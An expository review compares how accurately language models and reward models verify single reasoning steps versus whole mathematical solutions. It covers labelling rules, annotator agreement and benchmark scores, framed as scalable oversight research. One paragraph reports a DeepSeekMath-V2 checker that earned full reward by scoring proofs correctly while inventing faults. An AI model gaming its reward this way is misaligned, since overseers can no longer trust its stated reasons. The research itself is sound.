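# Evaluator accuracy on single reasoning steps compared with whole solutions

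## Judging one step and judging a whole solution

In a written solution to a hard problem, each line depends on earlier ones. A checker can give one verdict on the whole solution or a separate verdict on each line. The choice matters more now that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write long arguments faster than people can check them. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) notes that human checking of such proofs is expensive and slow, and developers increasingly use other models to do it.

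People also find it hard to read a whole solution in one go. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users who had looked for errors in a model's written reasoning, which can run to more than a hundred steps. Several found the reasoning too long to understand clearly, and four could not trace premises to conclusions where it branched or corrected itself. Nine heavy users are a small sample, but I find their complaint plausible.

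One response is to split the check into small judgements that a person or a modest model can manage. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, link automatic error-finding to "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that approach or exceed human ability. Splitting the check works only if the small judgements are more accurate than a single judgement of the whole solution, and if correct verdicts on the steps together give a correct verdict on the solution. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where steps are distinct and errors fairly clear-cut. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), it is an open question whether feedback on steps works as well in medicine, law or biology.

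### A worked example

The equation √(x + 6) = x is true only when x is 3, since √9 = 3. The number −2 fails because √4 is 2, not −2. A step is one numbered unit of a solution, usually a sentence, line or paragraph that makes a claim. Here are two flawed solutions to the equation, each in three steps.

| Step | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Squaring gives x² − x − 6 = 0. | Squaring gives x² − x − 6 = 0. |
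| 2 | So (x + 3)(x − 2) = 0. | So (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0. |
| 3 | The solutions are −3 and 2. | The solutions are 3 and −2. |

Version A has a local slip in step 2, where the product expands to x² + x − 6, with the wrong sign on the x term. An evaluator (the person or model that checks a solution) needs only steps 1 and 2 to catch it. Step 3 follows from step 2 and is wrong only because step 2 is, so its error is inherited. An evaluator reading the whole solution might also notice the bad factoring, or might substitute −3 into the original equation and find that it fails. Substitution would show that something is wrong, but not where.

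The algebra in Version B is correct. Any number that satisfies the original equation also satisfies the squared one, the factoring is right, and the roots of the factored equation are 3 and −2. But squaring can add solutions, so the three steps prove only that every solution is either 3 or −2, not that both numbers are solutions, and neither number is checked in the original equation. An evaluator who compares each line only with the line above will pass all three, but one who asks whether the last line answers the original question can find the problem with a single substitution. This is a global error, a fault of the whole solution that need not appear as a false statement or a bad inference in any one step.

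The boundary is less sharp than the table suggests. Step 3 refers to "the solutions", and a step judge who sees the original equation can read that as a claim about the original equation, which would make it false. Zheng and colleagues count missing conditions and missing justifications as errors of a step when they affect the solution's validity, so an annotator following their definition could well mark step 3. The checking instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also allow "whole solution" as the location of a fault, and they list a converse direction, which version B lacks, among the things an error can defeat. So whether step-by-step checking misses version B depends a good deal on what the step judge sees and what the rules count as errors of a step.

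Substitution exposes a false solution such as −2 but cannot reveal a missing one, so *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a separate check on the complete solution set.

### Three tasks

A *step verdict* is a judgement that one step is correct or incorrect. A *whole-solution verdict* is one judgement on the complete solution. *First-error localisation* lies between the two and is the task of identifying the earliest incorrect step or reporting that there is none. In Zheng and colleagues' formal definition, the evaluator receives a problem and steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁ and outputs the index of the earliest error, or −1 if every step is correct.

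They stop at the first error because the status of later steps is debatable. Step 3 of version A, for example, reasons well from a false premise. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, settle this with a rule that any step resting on an error counts as incorrect. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, worry instead that the first error in a long proof may be a trivial slip and the fatal one may come later. They therefore had experts read each proof to the end and mark the first error that invalidates it.

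Pandit and colleagues test all three tasks on the same 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, which contain 1,860 steps in total. They compute the whole-solution verdict from the step verdicts, rejecting a solution if the evaluator flags any step in it (the any-flag rule). The result therefore does not measure how well a model judges a whole solution when asked about it directly. The rule also rejects a sound solution if the evaluator wrongly flags even one step.

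Judging a whole solution also takes more than checking the final answer. For example, someone who made version A's slip but still wrote "x = 3" would pass an answer check. Zheng and colleagues had experts examine model-written solutions whose final answers were correct. The experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad set.

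### Process and outcome reward models

The same division exists in the training of AI systems. A reward model scores another model's output, either to train that model or to pick its best attempt. An *outcome reward model* scores only the whole solution, while a *process reward model* scores each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) set out the underlying distinction between the two kinds of feedback.

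In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built both an outcome model and a process model. They labelled solutions for the outcome model mostly by automatically checking the final answer. For the process model, they paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The process model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of those probabilities.

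They supervised only up to the first incorrect step, and argued that judging a solution amounts to finding its first mistake when there is no easily checked answer. That holds for version A, but it holds for version B only if the labeller marks a specific line as incorrect because the check is missing. If every line gets a positive label, the process model learns to rate version B as sound, while the outcome model, trained on the final answer, learns to rate it as unsound.

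There are two more reasons to be cautious about using process reward models as evidence about step checking. Some learn from estimates of how often a step leads to the right final answer, as Zheng and colleagues explain, and a wrong step can still lead there. Researchers have also usually tested these models by having them choose among many candidate solutions, which shows little about whether they can find the error in a single solution.

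### Measures

An evaluator's *detection rate* is the share of flawed items it flags, and its *false-rejection rate* is the share of correct items it flags. Neither means much alone, since an evaluator that flags everything detects every error but also rejects every correct item.

*Balanced F1* is the harmonic mean of the detection rate, D, and the acceptance rate on correct items, A (one minus the false-rejection rate). It equals 2DA / (D + A) and is low if either rate is low. In the step-verdict results of Pandit and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of correct steps and caught 14% of incorrect ones. The plain average of these rates is 56%, which could suggest moderate accuracy, but the balanced F1 is 25%.

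*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are flawed, and it depends on how common flaws are. Suppose an evaluator has a detection rate of 80% and a false-rejection rate of 10%. If 50 of 100 solutions are flawed, it raises 40 correct flags and 5 false ones, for a precision of 89%. If only 10 are flawed, it raises 8 correct flags and 9 false ones, and the same evaluator's precision drops to 47%.

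Another way to report both errors is to cap one and measure the other. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives detection rates with false rejections held to at most 5%. On 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam university competition, the deliberately weak model gpt-oss-120b, used as a plain judge, had a detection rate of zero because it could stay under the cap only by passing every solution. A vote over 16 samples from the same model reached 38.4%.

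The labels are easy to misread here because papers differ on which class is "positive". Kong and colleagues treat correct proofs as positive, so their "true negative rate" is the detection rate and their "false positive" is a bad proof that the evaluator accepted. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses "false positive" for the opposite mistake, a correct step marked incorrect. Lightman and colleagues use "false positive" for a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, count errors as positive, so they call the detection rate "recall".

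The meaning of "F1" also varies between sources. Zheng and colleagues use it for balanced F1, while He and colleagues use it for ordinary F1, which is calculated from precision and recall. All rates below follow the definitions given here, whatever name the source used.

### Why raw scores on the three tasks do not compare

Random guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no verdict about a whole solution, but only a tenth of the time when picking the one faulty step out of ten. A score of 50% is therefore no better than chance for whole-solution verdicts but well above chance for locating the faulty step, especially in longer solutions.

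Published baselines do not always allow for this. Pandit and colleagues treat 50% as chance on all three tasks, so they describe Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model with a localisation score of 37%, as well below chance. Their solutions average 9.3 steps. A guesser who reports "no error" half the time and otherwise names a step at random would find the right step in about 5% of flawed solutions. That gives a balanced F1 of roughly 10%, so the model is far better than a guesser, though still poor.

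*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) handles the difference by using separate metrics. It uses plain accuracy for localisation and, for the yes-or-no verdict, a correlation coefficient that falls to about zero when a model gives nearly every solution the same verdict. This is sounder, but the two scores are still on different scales. Testing whether step checking beats whole-solution checking requires combining the step verdicts into a verdict on the whole solution and comparing it with a one-pass verdict on the same solutions, at similar false-rejection rates.

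Even then, an evaluator can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Someone might correctly reject version B but wrongly blame the factoring, which would make the criticism useless. Zeng and colleagues measured how often this happens on grade-school problems, asking in a single prompt for the verdict, the first wrong step and the reason. GPT-4-Turbo, a strong model at the time, rejected 91.8% of the flawed solutions but named the right step in only 48.8% of them, so nearly half of its correct rejections identified the wrong step. It got both the step and the reason right in 46.3% of the flawed solutions.

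The gap persists in newer models. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 rejected 94% of flawed solutions and located the first error in 63% of them. Part of that difference comes from using separate prompts for the two tasks. Skywork-PRM-7B, a small process reward model, rejected 96% of the flawed solutions but also 82% of the correct ones, and it located the first error in 5% of the flawed solutions.

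Kong and colleagues scored evaluators on 888 university-level proofs, first on the verdict alone and then on whether the stated error and its location also matched the experts' analysis. The stricter standard cut the average detection rate by 12.3 points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, detection fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

Training can lead a proof checker to give the right score for the wrong reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a checker for matching experts' scores. The reward did not depend on the faults the checker listed, so it could earn the full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly while inventing faults. They then trained a second model to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and added its judgement to the reward. The average quality of the checker's analyses, as graded by the second model, rose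 from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of its scores stayed the same, so a test of the scores alone would have shown no improvement.

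## How people label steps, and how far the labels can be trusted

Researchers score an evaluator's step checking by comparing its verdicts with annotators' labels, and they count each disagreement as the evaluator's mistake. This is fair only if the labels are correct and the annotators and the evaluator apply the same definition of a wrong step.

Much of the evidence comes from four human-labelled datasets. Lightman and colleagues released their 800,000 labels as PRM800K in 2023. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 model-written solutions to simple puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically. ProcessBench, from Zheng and colleagues, contains 3,400 solutions, and Hard2Verify, from Pandit and colleagues, contains 200 olympiad-level solutions.

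### Where a step ends

Before people can label steps, someone has to divide the solution into them. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. Pandit and colleagues asked models to wrap each step in tags, and discarded responses made of a few long, dense steps. Zheng and colleagues found the models' own paragraph breaks too inconsistent to use, because some solutions were split into fragments and others had several inferences in one block. They removed every break and had a language model insert new ones.

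Spoken and musical material has even fewer natural boundaries. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning about audio clips for *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* and had a model divide it into steps. They told the model to aim for five to twelve steps and to avoid any shorter than about 80 characters.

How a solution is divided into steps affects step-level figures. If a ten-line solution has one wrong line, merging the lines in pairs raises the share of wrong steps from 10% to 20% and doubles the chance of guessing which step is wrong. Step-level figures from datasets that divide solutions differently are therefore not quite comparable, even if the annotators follow identical rules.

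### What makes a step wrong

A false statement is an easy mistake to label. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* asked annotators to identify the first "major mistake", which meant either incorrect information or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution.

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues gave labellers stricter rules: a step was neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable and correct and contained only easily verified computations, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. A correct step with a hard-to-verify calculation can therefore get the same label as a false one, and an evaluator that accepts it will seem to have missed an error. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring beyond mathematics, similarly counts a step as bad if it takes extensive effort to verify.

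Labeling rules also differ on small errors. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues told annotators to record every error, "no matter how minor". Annotators also had to confirm that the conditions of each cited theorem hold, and that any case said to follow "by a similar argument" really does. Kong and colleagues separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, which a minor correction can repair without changing the proof's strategy. If a proof's only fault is a recoverable error in step 2, an evaluator that names step 2 as the first error is right by Hard2Verify's rules but wrong if the task is to find the first fatal error.

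### Steps after the first error

The bad factoring in Version A of the worked example raised the problem of how to label steps that inherit an earlier error. Annotation schemes handle this problem in at least four ways, and a longer version of that solution shows how they differ.

| Step | Stop at the first error | Label the solution so far | Wrong if it rests on the error | Wrong if it puts the error to use |
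|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Squaring gives x² − x − 6 = 0. | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. So (x + 3)(x − 2) = 0. | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3. We now have the factors x + 3 and x − 2. | no label | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 4. So x is −3 or 2. | no label | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5. Factoring step 1 again gives (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0. | no label | wrong | correct | correct |

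The most common choice is to stop labeling at the first error, as in BIG-Bench Mistake, ProcessBench and nearly all of PRM800K. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) goes further and deletes everything after the first error. In its example, a model drops a pair of brackets from a logical expression, and several later simplifications are valid for the altered expression but useless for the original.

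Stopping at the first wrong step also leaves fewer solutions for testing. Most of the test solutions in PRM800K end there, so Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete ones that could be used to test error finding.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* uses the rule in the second column. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defends this rule by arguing that once an error has occurred, the correctness of a single step is ill-defined, but the correctness of the solution up to that step is still well-defined. Under this rule, the label on step 5 describes steps 1 to 5 together, so if an earlier step is wrong, step 5 is labeled "wrong" however good it is.

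That is awkward for current reasoning models, which often backtrack after a mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore counts a step as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach, and as incorrect if it builds on the mistake. Pandit and colleagues' rule on inherited errors, which they took from strict competition marking, produces much the same labels.

Zhao and colleagues are more lenient. After an error, they still label a step correct if it merely restates or organises what came before, and label it wrong only if it uses the error to reach a conclusion or rule out an answer. The distinction is subtle, and annotators could easily disagree about step 3 in the table.

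These conventions can change scores considerably. The rates that Pandit and colleagues report imply 158 flawed solutions containing 780 incorrect steps, or about five each. Some of these steps introduce new mistakes and others follow from earlier ones, but the yes-or-no labels do not distinguish them. An evaluator that finds one original mistake and marks every step that depends on it as incorrect may get credit five times, while one that finds the same mistake but judges each later step on its own terms gets credit once. Pandit and colleagues state their rule in the prompt, but a process reward model takes no such instruction, and if it was trained on PRM800K, that data gave it no labelled examples of steps that come after a mistake.

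### Errors with no line of their own

A proof that omits a case may contain no false sentence, so the annotator has nothing obvious to mark. Under Pandit and colleagues' rule, if the whole proof omits a case, the annotator marks its last step as incorrect and explains why. If the derivation of an intermediate result omits one, the annotator marks the step that states the result and every later step that depends on it.

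They illustrate the second half with a proof about all real numbers that treats positives and negatives separately but covers only integers in the positive case. The annotator marks the line that concludes the positive case, then any line that relies on it. The proof also leaves out zero, which they do not mention, so its last line would still be wrong even if the positive case were repaired. Under the same rule, the annotator would mark Version B, the solution that never checks its roots in the original equation, on its final line.

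The rule assigns every omission to a step, but that step can be far from where the argument went wrong. Suppose a ten-step proof starts working through cases at step 3, never claims that its list is complete, and leaves one out. Under the rule, the first error is at step 10. An evaluator that marks step 3 fails the localisation test even though it has correctly identified where the argument went wrong. The Hard2Verify prompts cover inherited errors but not the rule on missing cases, so an evaluator would have to guess that rule.

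Some omissions can be traced to a specific step. In a word-sorting solution from BIG-Bench Mistake, the fourth step orders the list but drops the word "hypochlorite". The annotators could mark that step because it was presented as the complete order. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues also count omissions as errors, but they had annotators judge each step using their own expertise and did not ask them to record the type of error. The ProcessBench labels therefore cannot be used to measure how well evaluators do on omissions in particular.

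Error locations are even less precise in research papers, where the unit may be a theorem with several propositions inside its proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) treats the places a paper's author later corrected as the true error locations. In its main results, flagging a proposition inside the faulty theorem counts as a match. A stricter count requires the flagged location to be at the same level of the hierarchy as the corrected one. The proposed method beats its baseline under both counts, and by more under the stricter one, although the evaluator's findings are the same in both.

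### How often annotators agree

People agree almost perfectly when they label easy material. Tyen and colleagues had at least three annotators without special expertise mark each solution in four of their five tasks, and took the majority label. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they do no better than chance, ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. The tasks were chosen because their mistakes were likely to be unambiguous, so these figures are close to the highest one could expect. For the fifth task, which involves matching brackets, a program labelled most of the steps by comparing them with the expected ones.

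The quality control behind PRM800K is harder to turn into an error rate. Lightman and colleagues admitted labellers who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. They then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round of work and removed people whose quality dropped too low. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. The 75% threshold applied only to admission, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the finished labels, which may be much better. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* describes an earlier, smaller project in which 20% of solutions were labelled twice. Removing annotators with low agreement and problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous cut about a fifth of the data.

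ProcessBench provides the best evidence of disagreement on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, who first had to pass an exam. The annotators still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues dropped any solution on which no three agreed.

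Among the remaining solutions, the first three experts agreed immediately on 95.9% of the correct grade-school solutions and 66.7% of the flawed ones. For the hardest olympiad set, the figures were 80.1% and 47.8%. Agreement is lower on flawed solutions partly because experts who agree that a solution is flawed can still name different steps, while all experts who find no error give the same label.

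ProcessBench discarded about 30% of solutions because experts could not agree on where the error was or whether there was one. Given this and the agreement figures, the first three experts probably agreed on a little under half of all the solutions they were given. The published labels are much more reliable than this suggests, since three experts agreed on each one. But the discarded solutions are probably harder for evaluators too, so ProcessBench scores likely overstate evaluators' accuracy.

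Pandit and colleagues had one annotator grade each solution and three rounds of reviewers check the work, rather than having annotators vote. They employed 52 people, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading took 90 minutes on average and reviewing took 63, which comes to 510 hours for 200 solutions and matches their reported total of "over 500". The 63 minutes must therefore cover all three reviews, or about 20 minutes each. Reviewers who spend 20 minutes checking a colleague's finished labels are not grading the solution afresh, and may well overlook errors the annotator missed. The paper gives no agreement rate. Annotators could also use language models as aids, so the labels are not fully independent of the kind of system being tested.

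In some newer datasets, models label the steps first and people check the labels. Zhao and colleagues had two models from different companies label every step. On a sample of 200 solutions where the models fully agreed, two human reviewers agreed with each other on over 95% of error positions. Where the models disagreed, people labelled the solutions themselves, and a third person settled any differences.

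Other checks are less reassuring. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), on models that write software tests, reports that human checkers changed 46 of 450 step labels, so up to 46 of its 150 examples, nearly a third, had at least one wrong label. In *PRO-Step* (2026), on systems that search documents before answering, researchers agreed with a model's labels 84% of the time. Agreement between that model and a stronger one depended heavily on the kind of step. Kappa, a chance-corrected measure like alpha, was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the models judged whether a passage added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, so the 0.12 is a rough estimate.

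The cheapest way to label a step is to check whether it can lead to the right final answer, which doesn't require anyone to read the step. *SCAN* (2025) counts a step as correct if any of a model's continuations from it reaches that answer. A weak model can fail even after a good step, so the label partly reflects the model's ability. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies self-correction as one reason such labels are too generous, since a model can recover from a wrong step and still reach the right answer.

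Bad labels also harm the evaluators trained on them, some more than others. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) randomly flipped a share of the PRM800K labels before training. Process reward models that output only a score were highly sensitive to the flipped labels, while those that write out a rationale held up well in mathematics.

### Solutions wrongly marked correct

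Experts can agree on a label and still be wrong, since all three can overlook the same gap. In under 1% of ProcessBench cases, the experts agreed on "no error" for a solution whose final answer was wrong. Unless the reference answer was itself mistaken, they had missed an error in every such solution. Zheng and colleagues removed these cases, most of which were olympiad problems. Checking the final answer cannot reveal a missed error when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

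Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, looked directly for errors that human graders had missed. They used IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 olympiad-level proofs with human grades, and counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks. Several models then checked each proof multiple times, and a model's verdict was to reject the proof if any one of its checks found a flaw. Huang and colleagues read some of the rejections of proofs with full marks and classified the model's complaint in each as critical, minor or nonsense.

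| Model | Rejections read | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the strongest model, eight of ten apparent false alarms were real errors that the graders had missed. The samples are small, and a 95% interval around eight in ten runs from roughly 44% to 97%. The reviewers were also testing their own method, and they judged each case with the model's criticism in front of them. Their "critical" category includes gaps that are hard to fill as well as outright errors. Even allowing for all this, the top three rows are hard to explain as ordinary false alarms.

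Label errors can have a large effect on measured false-rejection rates. On the full set, GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the proofs marked correct. If half of those rejections were justified, as in the sample, then out of every 100 proofs marked correct, 7.5 were flawed and the model wrongly rejected 7.5 of the remaining 92.5. Its false-rejection rate would be about 8%, assuming that the 20 sampled cases are typical and that the proofs it accepted are sound.

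The figure could fall further, to about 3%, if rejections for minor faults also counted as justified. Huang and colleagues treat these cases as a matter of subjective standards, but the rejections probably should not count as justified, because the prompt told the models to accept a solution whose only faults were minor and easy to fix.

How much to correct a measured false-rejection rate for label errors depends on the evaluator. Qwen3-30B-A3B's objections were baseless in 18 of 20 cases, so its rate needs almost no correction. Label errors lower the scores of the strongest evaluators most, because they find mistakes the graders missed. A benchmark with such errors will therefore understate the gap between strong and weak models.

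Huang and colleagues did not review proofs that the graders had marked as flawed and the model had accepted, so their audit covers only one of the two kinds of disagreement. Pandit and colleagues looked at the other kind in Hard2Verify, using a weaker model, Seed-OSS-36B, and found that the humans did better. In one solution, the model accepted a step that assumed an equality held for every value when it had been proved at only one point. In another, it accepted an argument by cases that left out one of the cases.

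IMO-GradingBench also has grades for whole proofs, so the audit does not measure errors in step labels. Projects that relabel steps have other purposes. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) sorted the negative steps of PRM800K by type of error, because a negative label alone does not show what is wrong, and dropped samples in which the new categories showed no error. Such a filter removes human labelling mistakes, but it also removes real errors that the relabelling missed, which may be the subtle ones.

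Errors that annotators miss could still matter a good deal for step-labelled data, because a solution counts as correct only if they found nothing wrong in any step. Hard2Verify has just 42 such solutions, and GPT-5 rejected six of them, a false-rejection rate of 14%. If an audit found real errors in three of those six, the rate would fall to 8%.

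## How often models find the first error

In a first-error localisation test, the model gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Zheng and colleagues give an example from ProcessBench that asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, since cosine repeats every 360°. The error is in the third paragraph, which uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and is missing a minus sign. Steps are numbered from zero, so the correct answer is 2. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, found the error by testing the identity at 30°, where the two sides have opposite signs.

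Scoring is all or nothing, so an evaluator that answers 3 here gets no more credit than one that finds no error. An evaluator's *localisation rate* is the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step. Balanced F1 on this task combines that rate with the acceptance rate on correct solutions. On Hard2Verify, for example, GPT-5 located the error in 99 of 158 flawed solutions (62.7%) and accepted 33 of 42 correct ones (78.6%), for a Balanced F1 of 69.7.

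General-purpose models write out their checks before answering. Process reward models only score the steps, so researchers choose a threshold and take the first step that scores below it as the first error. For two Skywork models, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on grade-school problems and kept it for the harder sets. The larger model's result fell from 70.8 on the easiest set to 21.0 on the hardest, and part of that fall may have occurred because the threshold didn't suit the harder problems.

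### From ProcessBench to Hard2Verify

When ProcessBench came out in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini led with an average score of 87.9 across the benchmark's four sets of problems. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9. The best process reward model, which Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels of PRM800K, averaged 56.5, and the other process reward models averaged between 26.6 and 42.1.

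Scores generally fell as the problems got harder, and localisation rates fell more than acceptance rates. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that o1-mini's localisation rate dropped from 88.9% on the grade-school set to 74.8% on the hardest olympiad set, while its acceptance rate dropped from 97.9% to 91.7%.

Process reward models soon improved, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 78.3 on ProcessBench. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested it on Hard2Verify, where it scored 37.3. Some general-purpose models dropped further between the two benchmarks. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 61.2 to 16.4, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 58.0 to 2.5. On Hard2Verify, the Llama model located the error in only 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

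The score of 37.3 seems to rest on a small sample, about half the benchmark. The underlying percentages are consistent with the model locating the error in 23 of 82 flawed solutions and accepting 10 of 18 correct ones. An acceptance rate based on 18 cases is very rough. But the score would have fallen even if the model had accepted every correct solution, because its localisation rate of 28% would have limited it to 44.

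The cause is harder to identify because Hard2Verify differs from ProcessBench in several ways. Its problems are more difficult, and most require open-ended answers such as proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its solutions, while older Qwen and Llama models wrote those in ProcessBench. Its labels are also stricter, since a step that is true but poorly justified counts as wrong. Length probably matters little, since solutions average 9.3 steps in Hard2Verify and flawed solutions in the hardest part of ProcessBench average 8.6.

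### Three scores for the same solutions

Pandit and colleagues report balanced F1 on three tasks. These are the scores for seven of their evaluators:

| Evaluator | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
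| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The whole-solution score, in the middle column, is the highest in every row. It is derived from the step verdicts through the any-flag rule, so it does not show that one overall judgement works better than many small ones. The rule makes the task more forgiving, since a flag on any step of a flawed solution counts as a success, even if the flagged step is sound.

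OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models score almost the same on whole solutions but differ by 15 points on finding the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score in the last column is partly due to false alarms. When asked for the first error in a separate prompt, it reported an error in 20 of the 42 correct solutions.

### Scores from 2026

Recent work on ProcessBench has mostly compared small models. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 65.9 for Qwen3-8B with the standard prompt and 72.3 with the paper's own method. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result of the models compared. Zhang and colleagues' GPRM model, with 14 billion parameters, reached 75.8 in November 2026. They claim a lead of 5.4 points over strong baselines. That is the lead over R-PRM,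 but their table also includes GenPRM-7B, which scored 74.3, 1.5 points behind GPRM.

The highest score in that table is still o1-mini's 87.9, from December 2024. The only proprietary models in the table are GPT-4o and o1-mini, so it doesn't show whether current frontier models would score higher.

Hard2Verify results for newer frontier models cover only the task of judging each step. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 with the original prompt and got 85.3, practically the same as GPT-5's 85.8. With their own prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5.

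The last of these is lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.1, but the prompts differ. The newer prompt tells the evaluator to drop any complaint it cannot make specific, which probably makes it miss some real errors. With that prompt, the best of three runs of gpt-oss-120B scored 69.3, compared with 74.6 in the original study. The top score may not have risen between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 because both are close to the limit imposed by errors in the human labels.

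The newest first-error scores on Hard2Verify come from small and mid-sized models. Zhou and colleagues report 30.4 for Qwen3-14B and 41.5 for FARE-20B, a version of gpt-oss-20B trained specifically to evaluate, and their method raised FARE-20B's score to 51.1. GPT-5 still has the highest first-error score in these studies. It scored 69.7 when asked directly for the first wrong step and 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues took the first error from its verdicts on every step. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* also uses Hard2Verify, but it gives precision and recall on the wrong steps, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

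*CatchBench* (2026) tested newer models on a related task. Eleven models read records of failed runs by AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and had to name the step that decided the failure. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the eleven, at 45%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested separately, also missed the decisive step in about half of the runs. Every run had failed, so the models did not have to decide whether there was an error, but they saw at most 1,500 characters of each step.

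### Evaluators that accept nearly everything

Weak evaluators do poorly on Hard2Verify mainly because they miss wrong steps. The general-purpose models accepted between 84% and 98% of correct steps but caught between 10% and 79% of wrong ones. OpenAI's o3 accepted 95% of correct steps and caught 62% of wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 98% and caught 44%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also accepted 98% but caught 10%, so it marked nearly every step as correct.

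This ordering roughly follows how well the models solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model may need some ability to solve problems before it can check solutions. They also find that checking is easier than solving. For each problem, they compared the share of steps that a model got right with the share of its own steps that it later judged accurately, and the second was consistently higher. I don't think this comparison proves much. A model that calls every step correct will agree with the human labels on exactly the steps it got right, so the two shares will be equal even though it finds no errors.

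Detection also depends on which model wrote the solution. All three models that wrote solutions also evaluated them, and each found Claude Sonnet 4's errors the easiest to catch. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both found Gemini's the hardest. Claude wrote 68 of the 158 flawed solutions, out of 72 it wrote in total. The overall detection rates would probably be lower on a set with more of Gemini's mistakes.

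Longer reasoning helps. Moving from low to high effort raised gpt-oss-120B's step score from 61.5 to 74.6. Pandit and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 short attempts by gpt-oss-20B. Zhou and colleagues found that voting also did little to help models locate the first error. With eight votes, Qwen3-8B's localisation rate on Hard2Verify went from 18.0% to 18.8%, while its acceptance rate went from 78.6% to 92.1%.

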